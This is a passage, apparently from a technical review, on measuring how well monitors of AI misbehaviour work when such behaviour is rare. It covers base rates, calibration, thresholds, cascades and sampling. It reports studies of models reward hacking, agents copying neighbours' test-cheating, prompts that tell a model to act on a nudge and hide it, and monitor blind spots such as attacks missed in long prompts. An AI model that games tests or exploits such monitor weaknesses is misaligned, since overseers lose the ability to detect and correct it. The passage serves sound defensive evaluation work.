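When positives are common, a monitor can have high precision despite a false positive rate that would make it unusable where positives are rare. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is computed. They used a language model to repeatedly rewrite another model's instructions to raise its reward. A monitor then read the resulting instructions and flagged those that described a hack.

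In one setting, the model answered multiple-choice questions. Half of them included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned a reward for giving that answer. The rewriting process usually found this quickly, so nearly all the instructions mentioned the hint, and the monitor flagged 603 of 632.

Biddulph and Carroll report a precision of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 54% for this setting, but the two figures use different cutoffs. The precision figure counts instructions as positive if they made the model hack at least 40% of the time, while the false positive rate covers instructions that led to hacking at most 20% of the time. With a 20% cutoff for both, precision is 0.95. Of the study's other two settings, one rewarded a model for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users, and the other rewarded a model for avoiding criticism of its own word puzzles.

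We can reconstruct the rest of each confusion matrix from the reported counts, and use it to work out what precision would be if only 10% of instructions led to hacking:

| Setting | Base rate | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | 91% | 95% | 99% | 54% | 17% |
| Agreeing with delusions | 45% | 94% | 87% | 4% | 69% |
| Word puzzles | 61% | 94% | 48% | 5% | 51% |

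The three precisions are almost identical, even though the monitors behaved differently. On hinted questions, flagging every set of instructions would have given a precision of 91%. On word puzzles, the monitor missed about half of the positives. The three settings differ clearly in precision when it is calculated at a common base rate.

The 54% figure makes the monitor look worse than it is. Most of those false positives were instructions that did tell the model to use a hint, but that the model didn't follow reliably. The monitor classified the instructions' content correctly, and they counted as negative only because the label depended on the model's later behaviour. These flags might even be useful to someone screening instructions before use.

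### A detection advantage that disappeared

Some studies report only the share of positives that a monitor catches. This is a fair way to compare monitors with similar false positive rates, but a monitor that flags more of everything will also catch more misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) checked for this with a version of g-mean² that separates easy negatives from hard ones.

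Seven reasoning models were given tasks that contained an irrelevant detail, or nudge. In one task, the model graded an essay after it was told that the grader's boss had written it. The prompt either mentioned the detail in passing (implicit delivery) or instructed the model to act on it and hide that it had done so (explicit delivery). A case was positive if the nudge changed the model's answer or rating. The monitor, GPT-5, read the chain of thought and decided whether it showed the nudge's influence.

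There were two kinds of negative. In the first, the nudge was present but had no effect. In the second, there was no nudge at all, but the researchers told the monitor that there had been one. The metric combines recall with the share of each kind that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged:

g-mean² = recall × √(share of nudged negatives cleared × share of un-nudged negatives cleared)

The square root gives both kinds of negative equal influence, regardless of how many there are of each. Without it, many easy negatives could hide a failure on the hard ones. For example, if a monitor cleared 99.8% of un-nudged cases and 52.6% of nudged ones, and un-nudged cases were nine times as common, it would clear 95% of all negatives.

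| Task | Delivery | Recall | Nudged negatives cleared | Un-nudged negatives cleared | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Implicit | 16.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 0.159 |
| Binary choice | Explicit | 62.3% | 61.3% | 99.4% | 0.487 |
| Rating | Implicit | 57.4% | 71.9% | 99.8% | 0.486 |
| Rating | Explicit | 68.5% | 52.6% | 99.8% | 0.496 |
| Hard questions | Implicit | 18.7% | 91.2% | 98.1% | 0.177 |
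| Hard questions | Explicit | 60.3% | 74.7% | 98.1% | 0.516 |

On the rating tasks, explicit delivery raised the monitor's recall by 11 percentage points but left g-mean² almost unchanged, because the monitor gained detections mostly by flagging more often. Without the easy, un-nudged negatives, balanced accuracy is higher with implicit delivery (0.65) than with explicit delivery (0.61). But for binary choices and hard questions, explicit influence was also much easier to detect on g-mean², so the study's main finding holds in those settings.

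Duzan and Stickland point out that the explicit negatives are unusually difficult. A model that receives an instruction and doesn't act on it may still discuss the instruction in its chain of thought, and such discussion counts as evidence of influence under the monitor's guidelines. The lower clearance rate therefore reflects the kind of negative as well as the monitor's skill.

A fourth task, writing code, had too few negatives, whereas most monitoring data has too few positives. Explicit delivery changed the model's choice of software library in about 99% of cases, so only 15 nudged negatives remained. The monitor flagged all 15, which would make g-mean² zero despite a recall of 94.3%, so Duzan and Stickland sensibly reported no g-mean² for this task.

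The metric has its own weaknesses and can score an informative monitor below a random one. A monitor that flips a fair coin scores 0.25, since it catches half of the positives and clears half of the negatives. The monitor for implicit binary choices scored only 0.159, yet it was much more informative than a coin because it rarely flagged a negative, so its few alarms were evidence of a real positive.

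Like balanced accuracy, g-mean² changes little between small false positive rates. A monitor with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both kinds of negative scores 0.90, and one with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.89. Yet at a base rate of 0.1%, the first would raise about 53 false alarms per detection and the second about 11.

### Using a cheap monitor as a filter

A monitor with a high false positive rate can still be useful if its alarms go to a better monitor instead of a person. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* proposes a cascade in which a probe checks every conversation and a language model checks only some of them. The probe's extra false alarms then use computing time but do not directly reach users or reviewers.

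Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations are positive. A probe with 90% recall and a 20% false positive rate would pass 900 positives and 19,800 negatives to a language model. If the language model has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it would flag 720 of those positives and 198 of the negatives, for a precision of 78%. If it were run on all 100,000 conversations without the probe, it would flag 800 positives and 990 negatives, for a precision of 45%. The cascade would also reduce the number of conversations the language model processes by about four fifths.

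This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. In practice, they will often misclassify the same conversations, so the second stage would remove fewer false alarms. In the study, averaging the scores of a probe and a language model worked better than using either alone, even when the language model was the weaker of the two, which is some evidence that their errors differ.

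When positives are rare, however, a deployed cascade would have to pass the highest-scoring conversations to the language model. The study instead ranked all conversations by probe score and passed on those nearest the middle, where the probe was considered least certain. On half-positive data, the middle is roughly where positives give way to negatives. If only 1% of conversations were positive, the middle would consist almost entirely of ordinary negatives, while most positives would be near the top and would never reach the language model. The study also tested selecting from the top or bottom and found that the middle worked most consistently, but that comparison used balanced data.

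## Calibrated probabilities, costs and changing base rates

Precision describes a whole batch of flags, but someone deciding what to do about a single transcript needs the probability that this transcript is bad. Many monitors output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like such a probability, but it can be far too high if the developers trained the monitor on balanced data. If the probability is trustworthy, developers can set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and adjust the probability when the base rate changes.

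### What calibration measures

A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 20% of the transcripts that it gives a 20% chance of being bad are in fact bad. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of examples in each bin.

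AUROC depends only on how a monitor ranks examples, so it doesn't measure calibration. Squaring a calibrated monitor's probabilities would ruin its calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested monitors for detecting when language models rely on shortcuts in physics problems. The monitor that combined hidden states with other features had the highest AUROC and AUPRC, but also the highest calibration error, 0.171, compared with 0.091 for a simpler entropy baseline.

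A predictor can also be calibrated but useless. If it gives every input the base rate as its probability, its calibration error is zero. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) call this the climatological forecast, a term from meteorology, and note that it can't guide any decision.

Rare positives also make calibration errors look small. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor that gave every transcript a 1% chance of being bad would overstate the risk tenfold, but its expected calibration error would be only 0.009.

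### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. The score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). If an event has true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p = q, so forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe.

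A constant predictor that always states the base rate π has a Brier score of

π(1 − π)² + (1 − π)π² = π(1 − π)

That is 0.25 on balanced data but 0.000999 at a base rate of 0.1%. A Brier score of 0.001 therefore looks superb but requires no information about any individual transcript. The skill score corrects for this by comparing a forecast with the constant one:

skill score = 1 − Brier score / (π(1 − π))

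It is 0 for the constant predictor, 1 for a perfect forecast and negative for anything worse than the constant.

Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's tornado forecasts, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts. Group the examples by stated probability, and let pₖ be the probability stated for group k, oₖ the share of the group that is positive and nₖ its size. Then

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + π(1 − π)

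calibration term = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (oₖ − π)²

Resolution measures how well the forecast separates examples with different risks. The constant predictor puts every example in one group, so its resolution is zero.

Splitting the Brier score into calibration and resolution terms usually requires rounding the probabilities into bins, and according to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, this gives biased estimates of the terms. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each term is also a difference between two Brier scores. The calibration term is how much the score improves when the forecast is recalibrated, and the resolution term is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than the constant forecast.

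The transcript detector, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, shows how the parts behave. On balanced data, 98.9% of flagged transcripts and 9.2% of unflagged ones would be bad. Suppose the detector states those probabilities on the original 100,000 transcripts, where the true shares are 8.3% and 0.01%:

| Forecast | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
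| Always 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.00100 | 0 |
| Detector, balanced-data probabilities | 0.01725 | 0.00007 | 0.01818 | −17.2 |
| Detector, corrected probabilities | 0 | 0.00007 | 0.00093 | 0.07 |

The uncorrected Brier score of 0.018 is 18 times as large as the constant predictor's, though it might look low in a paper. Correcting the probabilities makes the skill score positive without changing which transcripts the detector flags. The skill score is still only 0.07, because even a flagged transcript is probably good.

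### Correcting for a new base rate

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the correction. For a single score, the strength of the evidence is how much more likely that score is among positives than among negatives. If that strength stays the same, only the base-rate odds need replacing:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose a monitor trained on balanced data gives a transcript a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is bad. The base-rate odds were 1 to 1 in the training data, but at a base rate of 0.1% they are 1 to 999. The corrected odds for this transcript are therefore 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The original score would have to exceed 0.999 for the transcript to be more likely bad than good.

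The correction doesn't change how the monitor ranks transcripts, so AUROC stays the same. It works only if the original scores were calibrated. For example, if only 80% of the balanced-data transcripts that scored 0.9 were bad, the corrected probability should be 0.4%, less than half of what the formula gives.

The correction also assumes that the positives and the negatives each look the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift. Flores and colleagues consider it reasonable in many clinical settings, where a disease produces similar symptoms however common it is.

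The assumption is less safe for AI monitors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions and left them fixed. The probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions and 5.73% of harmless cybersecurity requests, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The validation sessions were deliberately challenging, which probably explains most of the tenfold difference.

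The positives varied as well. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test sessions but 78.7% of harmful requests that stood alone.

If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the probe caught 90% of those sessions, its precision would be 1.6% with the test sessions' false positive rate and 14% with the coding sessions' rate. Adjusting for the base rate can't correct for that difference, because a flag is stronger evidence of harm in the coding sessions. The false positive rate can also be higher than expected, as when Gao's threshold for detecting hijacked agents was set for 10% false alarms but produced 20%.

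### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FA, a miss costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a transcript has probability p of being bad, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a transcript is 1%. The transcript that scored 0.9 has a corrected probability of 0.9%, just below the threshold. A developer who forgot the correction would flag it and many others like it.

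The same reasoning applies to a detector that only answers yes or no. Its flags are worth having if the misses they prevent cost more than the false alarms they add, meaning TP × C_miss > FP × C_FA. Dividing by the number of flags gives

precision > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the required precision is one half, which is also the condition for beating a constant predictor on accuracy. The transcript detector's precision of 8.3% is enough if a miss costs more than 11.1 times as much as a false alarm. For Finley's tornado forecasts, which had a precision of 28%, a miss had to cost only 2.6 times as much.

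However, precision is an average over all flags, so a detector can meet this condition and still produce flags that aren't worth reviewing. Raising the threshold would remove them.

Flores and colleagues measure the value of a set of decisions as net benefit, in units of true positives. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the transcript detector's 999 false alarms cancel out about 10 of its 90 detections, so using it is worth about 80 detections more than never flagging anything. Flores and colleagues also point out that a monitor with one fixed threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold. If the threshold is 1%, for example, reporting 60% instead of 40% doesn't change any decisions.

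Gao writes the value of an alarm policy as a benefit times recall, minus a cost times the false positive rate, minus the cost of running the monitor. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, so the benefit and cost figures have to include it. Gao did not measure those figures for any of the four benchmarks. They are often the hardest part to obtain, since few developers could say how much harm one missed act of deception would do.

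### Break-even precision in a reasoning experiment

Sometimes an experiment can measure both costs. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four language models solve mathematics problems and state their confidence after each step. Their confidence was almost useless for finding mistakes and had almost no resolution in the Brier score's sense. At the step where a solution first went wrong, it averaged between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the model.

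Theron then replaced the stated confidence with 10% and let the model continue, as software might do after an external monitor flagged a step. Compared with a stated confidence of 95%, this helped models recover from wrong steps but also made them abandon correct ones. If a share P of the flags are correct, the average change in the solve rate is

P × gain on wrong steps − (1 − P) × loss on correct steps

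Setting this to zero gives the break-even precision, loss / (gain + loss). This is the same formula as the cost-based threshold, with the loss as the cost of a false alarm and the gain as the cost of a miss.

In the "prompted" rows, the instructions also told the model to recheck its work whenever its confidence that the solution was on track fell below 50%.

| Model | Mode | Gain on wrong steps (points) | Loss on correct steps (points) | Break-even precision |
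|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Unprompted | 22.5 | 18.1 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | Prompted | 35.0 | 9.1 | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unprompted | 6.3 | 3.5 | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 15.0 | 5.8 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unprompted | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 15.9 | 22.8 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Unprompted | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Prompted | 2.5 | 11.0 | 81.4% |

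A monitor with 50% precision would help Phi-4 and Qwen but harm Llama and Mistral. The break-even precision also determines how common errors must be for a monitor to be worth using. With 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, a monitor would reach 20.5% precision if 1.4% of steps were wrong. For it to reach 81.4% precision, about 20% of steps would have to be wrong.

The lowest figure is uncertain because Phi-4's loss in the prompted mode was not statistically significant. All the figures assume that the monitor flags exactly the first wrong step. A real monitor would check every step and could disrupt a solution before any error occurred.

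### Error weights in Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had to make such a trade-off for a real product. They built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Their test data included five sets of attacks, two sets of ordinary traffic and two sets of hard negatives, which were harmless security questions such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

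They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They explained that attacks are very rare and that a monitor should almost never flag ordinary requests, while an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable.

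Weights like these combine the base rate with the costs. The expected cost per request is

π × C_miss × miss rate + (1 − π) × C_FA × false positive rate

On the test data, the two sets of ordinary traffic have a total weight of 100 and the five sets of attacks have a total weight of 25, a ratio of 4 to 1. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, this ratio would be right for a developer who considered a missed attack about 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 1,000 were an attack, it would be right for one who considered a missed attack about 250 times as bad. A developer whose traffic had a different share of attacks would therefore need different weights, even if they judged the two errors the same way.

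The reported totals do not match the stated weights. Recalculating them from the individual error rates reproduces the published figures only with a weight of 2 for missed attacks. The last column of the table uses the stated weight of 5:

| Classifier | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Reported error | Error with stated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a text monitor | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% | 3.1% |
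| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% | 4.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% | 7.3% |
| 20-head probe, maximum over tokens | 6.5% | 0.0% | 4.50% | 5.1% |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% | 12.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% | 8.5% |
| Attention-trained probe, maximum over tokens | 44.0% | 0.0% | 21.93% | 19.7% |

The long prompts were mostly computer code, and the ordinary ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe averaged its scores over all the tokens, which diluted any attack, and it missed 99% of the long attacks. Its reported error was still 6.18%, far lower than that of the attention-trained probe, which caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. The 20-head probe also caught every long attack, but with fewer false alarms and a reported error of 4.50%.

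The discrepancy in the weights changes some of the rankings. With the reported totals, the linear probe that takes the mean beats the one that uses a moving average, and the attention probe beats the 20-head probe. With the stated weights, both results reverse.

Earlier in the project, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, but they abandoned that weighting because it led to extremely high miss rates. In an appendix that gives results for it, the selected design flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 70% instead of 42% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories to evade detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has no threshold to adjust, ranked eighth instead of first even though its error rates were the same.

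A single weighted error is useful for choosing a threshold, but it can hide a complete failure on one kind of attack. An attacker who discovered that a probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts would send long prompts, increasing that category's share of attacks. Evaluations need to report the individual error rates beside the total.

### Deciding which cases a second monitor should check

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and the language model classifies the rest.

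To find the thresholds, they started with the language model classifying every request. They then moved requests to the probe from both ends of the ranking, counting the lowest-scoring requests as harmless and the highest-scoring as attacks. At each step, they chose the end that increased the weighted error less per language-model call avoided. The error could also fall, because the probe was sometimes right when the language model was wrong.

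The best cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars were wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A second check by the language model helps most when a request's probability of being an attack, p, is near the cost-based threshold. If the probe's probabilities are calibrated, deciding without the language model has an expected cost equal to the smaller of p × C_miss and (1 − p) × C_FA, which is highest when p equals the threshold. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so a request with a 1% chance of being an attack needs the second check more than one with a 50% chance, which the probe should flag without it.

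In the earlier study of high-stakes conversations, the language model instead received the conversations that the probe ranked in the middle, which suits balanced data but not data with rare positives. Thresholds based on weighted errors avoid this problem if the weights reflect the real base rate.

### When misbehaviour spreads between agents

A base rate measured last month may not hold today, or for every agent in the same system. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

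In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

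Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate for both groups:

| Agents | Base rate | Precision | False alarms per true positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a cheating neighbour | 44% | 98.6% | 0.01 |
| Without one | 2% | 64.7% | 0.54 |

The base-rate odds of cheating are 38.5 times as high for agents with a cheating neighbour as for agents without one. If the monitor was calibrated on agents without cheating neighbours and gives an agent with one a 10% chance of having cheated, the corrected probability is 81%. A monitor given data on which agents shared code could make this correction automatically.

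The rate can also drop to zero. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so every flag would have been a false alarm. Small changes in wording also affected the rate. Among agents with no previous submissions to look at, adding a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

These rates come from programming tasks designed to tempt agents into cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they aren't estimates for deployed systems. The assumption behind the correction could also fail just as the base rate rises. An honest agent that has seen a neighbour's cheat may discuss it in its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning could wrongly flag it as cheating.

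Developers who can't determine the base rate precisely can evaluate a monitor over a range of base rates. Flores and colleagues propose choosing a lower and an upper bound and averaging the net benefit between them, giving equal weight to equal steps in the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, a base rate of about 11% is halfway between 2% and 44%.

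## Measuring error rates when positives are scarce

The corrections and thresholds in the previous section treat recall and the false positive rate as known. In practice, they have to be estimated from labelled examples, which may include only a few dozen positives when misbehaviour is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained a useful spam probe on ten real spam emails, but they tested it on far more. They could have learned very little about its recall from only ten test positives.

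### Confidence intervals for recall and precision

If the positives in a test set are an independent random sample of those the monitor will meet, the number it catches follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% confidence interval (also called the Clopper-Pearson interval) leaves out any true recall that would give a count this high, or this low, less than 2.5% of the time:

| Positives | Caught | Measured recall | Exact 95% interval |
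|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 18.7% to 81.3% |
| 38 | 34 | 89.5% | 75.2% to 97.1% |
| 38 | 19 | 50% | 33.4% to 66.6% |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 85.0% to 93.8% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 42.9% to 57.1% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for recall takes about four times as many positives. Extra negatives don't help, so a test set with 10 positives and 100,000 negatives gives no more precise an estimate of recall than one with 10 of each. Switching to balanced accuracy or F1 doesn't help either, because both depend on the same uncertain recall estimate.

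The same method works for precision, with the number of flags in place of the number of positives. Precision is usually easier to measure because the flagged examples have already been identified. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to extract episodes of misalignment from logs of real coding sessions. Two annotators checked 200 of the extracted records and estimated a precision of 0.93, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.96. To check for missed episodes, the annotators had to read whole sessions, and they did this for only 30. Their average coverage rating was 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, which suggests that the model missed few episodes but isn't a measurement of recall.

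### When no errors appear

If an error has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. It applies to detections as well as errors. The monitor in Gao's study that caught none of 38 hijacked cases could still have a true recall of up to 7.6%.

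GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on *PreAct-Bench*, so its measured precision was 1.000. By the same rule, assuming the test included 500 ethical trajectories, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. With its recall of 69%, that rate would lower its precision to 91% at a base rate of 8%, 68% at 1.8% and 10% at 0.1%.

Applying the rule to the flags instead would make GPT-5.4 look much better. If there were also 500 unethical trajectories, GPT-5.4 would have flagged about 346, all correctly, and the rule would put its precision above 99%. But that limit holds only when half the data are positive. To show precision of at least 90% at a base rate of 0.1%, the evaluators would need about 39,000 negatives with no false alarms.

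### How many negatives a threshold needs

Developers usually set a threshold by running the monitor on negatives and finding a score that few of them exceed. The strictest threshold they can take from m negatives is the highest score among them. This threshold is too lenient for a false positive rate of α only if none of the m negatives came from the highest-scoring share α of all negatives, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability below δ, they need

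m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the minimum numbers are:

| Maximum false positive rate | Independent negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.003% | about 100,000 |

The last row is the limit calculated earlier for disallowed self-harm content in ChatGPT replies, if at least half of the flags are to be correct.

The web-browsing benchmark in Gao's October 2026 study had too few independent negatives to meet even the first row. It had only 23, which support a limit of 12.2% at best, so Gao could not set a threshold for it. Counting individual actions would have hidden the shortage, because many of the 2,237 browser actions in the test data came from the same run or the same kind of task. Gao instead counted task templates, of which only 28 were negative.

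With the minimum of 59 negatives, a threshold set at the highest negative score has a true false positive rate of only 1.7% on average. A developer who can tolerate 5% therefore misses more positives to be sure of staying within that limit. On the high-stakes benchmark, Gao had 69 negatives and could use only the highest score, which helps explain why that threshold was so cautious. On the refusal benchmark, which had 372 negatives, Gao could set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score and still meet the 5% limit.

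The calculation also assumes that the negatives in deployment resemble those used to set the threshold, which was not true of Gao's hijacked agents. If the two sets had been alike, a 10% threshold set from 100 negatives would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising alarms in 14 or more of the 75 negative test cases, as one monitor did. Setting the threshold with more negatives of the original kind would not have fixed this mismatch.

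### Finding positives to label

At a base rate of 0.1%, labelling 100,000 random examples yields about 100 positives. Evaluators can reduce the labelling needed by sampling more of the examples that the monitor scores highly. To correct for this uneven sampling, they weight each labelled example by one divided by its probability of selection, so an example with a 1-in-10 chance of selection counts as ten.

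Suppose a team has 100,000 transcripts and can label 2,000. It divides them into three groups by score:

| Group | Transcripts | Labelled | Weight | Bad ones found | Estimated bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Just below the threshold | 9,000 | 900 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Lowest scores | 90,000 | 600 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The team finds 42 bad transcripts, while a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two. The estimated recall is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. Without the weights, it would be 40/42, or 95%, because the labelled sample overrepresents flagged transcripts. If the team had labelled only flagged transcripts, it could have estimated precision (8%) but not recall, because it would have no data on the misses.

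The third group still leaves recall uncertain. Finding no bad transcripts among 600 is consistent with up to about 450 in the whole group, in which case recall would be only 15%. A single bad transcript in that sample would have counted as 150 and lowered the estimated recall from 80% to 32%. To be confident that the group contained fewer than ten, the team would have to label about 23,000 of its transcripts. Weighted sampling therefore works best when the scores are good enough that very few positives score low, but whether the scores are that good is part of what the team wanted to find out.

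Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the weights:

selection weight = views × (risk score + ε)

The small constant ε gives every viewed item a chance of being selected, even if its risk score is close to zero. The score affects only which items the system labels, and the reweighting corrects the estimate for that selection. Pinterest had run the system daily for over a year.

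Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, used weighted sampling to estimate the F1 of image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of a dataset. Their method labels a batch of images, uses the labels to recalibrate the classifier's scores, and then uses those scores to choose the next batch. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. For rare categories, however, they sampled only from the top of the ranking, and they acknowledge that this can undercount misses. Accepting this slight bias in exchange for much less noise was reasonable for their image classifiers. It would be riskier for a monitor that gives low scores to a whole type of deception, because the sample would never include the cases it missed.

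Sampling within score groups can reduce the noise further. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, using both score groups and importance weights gives a lower average squared error than using either alone.

### Errors in the labels

Even a large sample can mislead if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and annotators label all of those correctly but mislabel 0.5% of the good ones as bad. About 600 transcripts would then be labeled bad, roughly 500 of them wrongly. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 bad transcripts, so its apparent recall would be 100/600, or about 17%. On a balanced test set, the same error rate would lower its apparent recall only to 99.5%.

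Mistakes in the other direction matter much less. If annotators missed 0.5% of the bad transcripts, they would on average mislabel half a transcript.

A labelling error rate that is low enough for a constructed dataset can therefore be far too high for natural data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a balanced dataset of 163,016 transcripts with and without knowing falsehoods, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. This error rate hardly matters when half of the examples are positive. But if annotators mislabelled the same share of negatives at a base rate of 0.1%, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 12%.

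One remedy is to recheck every apparent positive, which takes little work because there are only about 600 in the example. Rechecking only the cases where the detector and the label disagree also removes errors, but it misses any mistakes the two share. Shared mistakes are a real risk when one language model supplies the labels and another serves as the monitor.

### Estimating the base rate from flags

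The share of transcripts that a monitor flags is a poor estimate of how often misbehaviour occurs, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The transcript detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it flags 1.089% of transcripts. The correction gives 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true base rate.

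The calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false positive rate can cause a large error in the result. If the true false positive rate were 1.05%, the estimated base rate should have been 0.04%. A 1% false positive rate measured on 10,000 negatives is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points in each direction, so the base rate estimate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%.

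The denominator is the score Peirce used to rate Finley's forecasts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small. A monitor that flags good and bad transcripts at almost the same rate provides little information about how many are bad.

These limits affected several recent studies. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. It wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%. The researchers therefore set the corrected estimate to zero whenever GPT-5.4 accepted fewer than 3.2% of pairs. That cut-off is very uncertain, because the exact confidence interval for 3 out of 94 runs from 0.7% to 9.0%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates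 for film recommendations was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Correcting for a monitor's errors is harder when it never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that language models checking conversations with transaction agents had a recall of roughly 20%. As a rough illustration, the paper estimates that if such a monitor flags 10% of cases, 29% to 56% of all cases are actually defective. In one part of its data, the monitor flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the number of defects.

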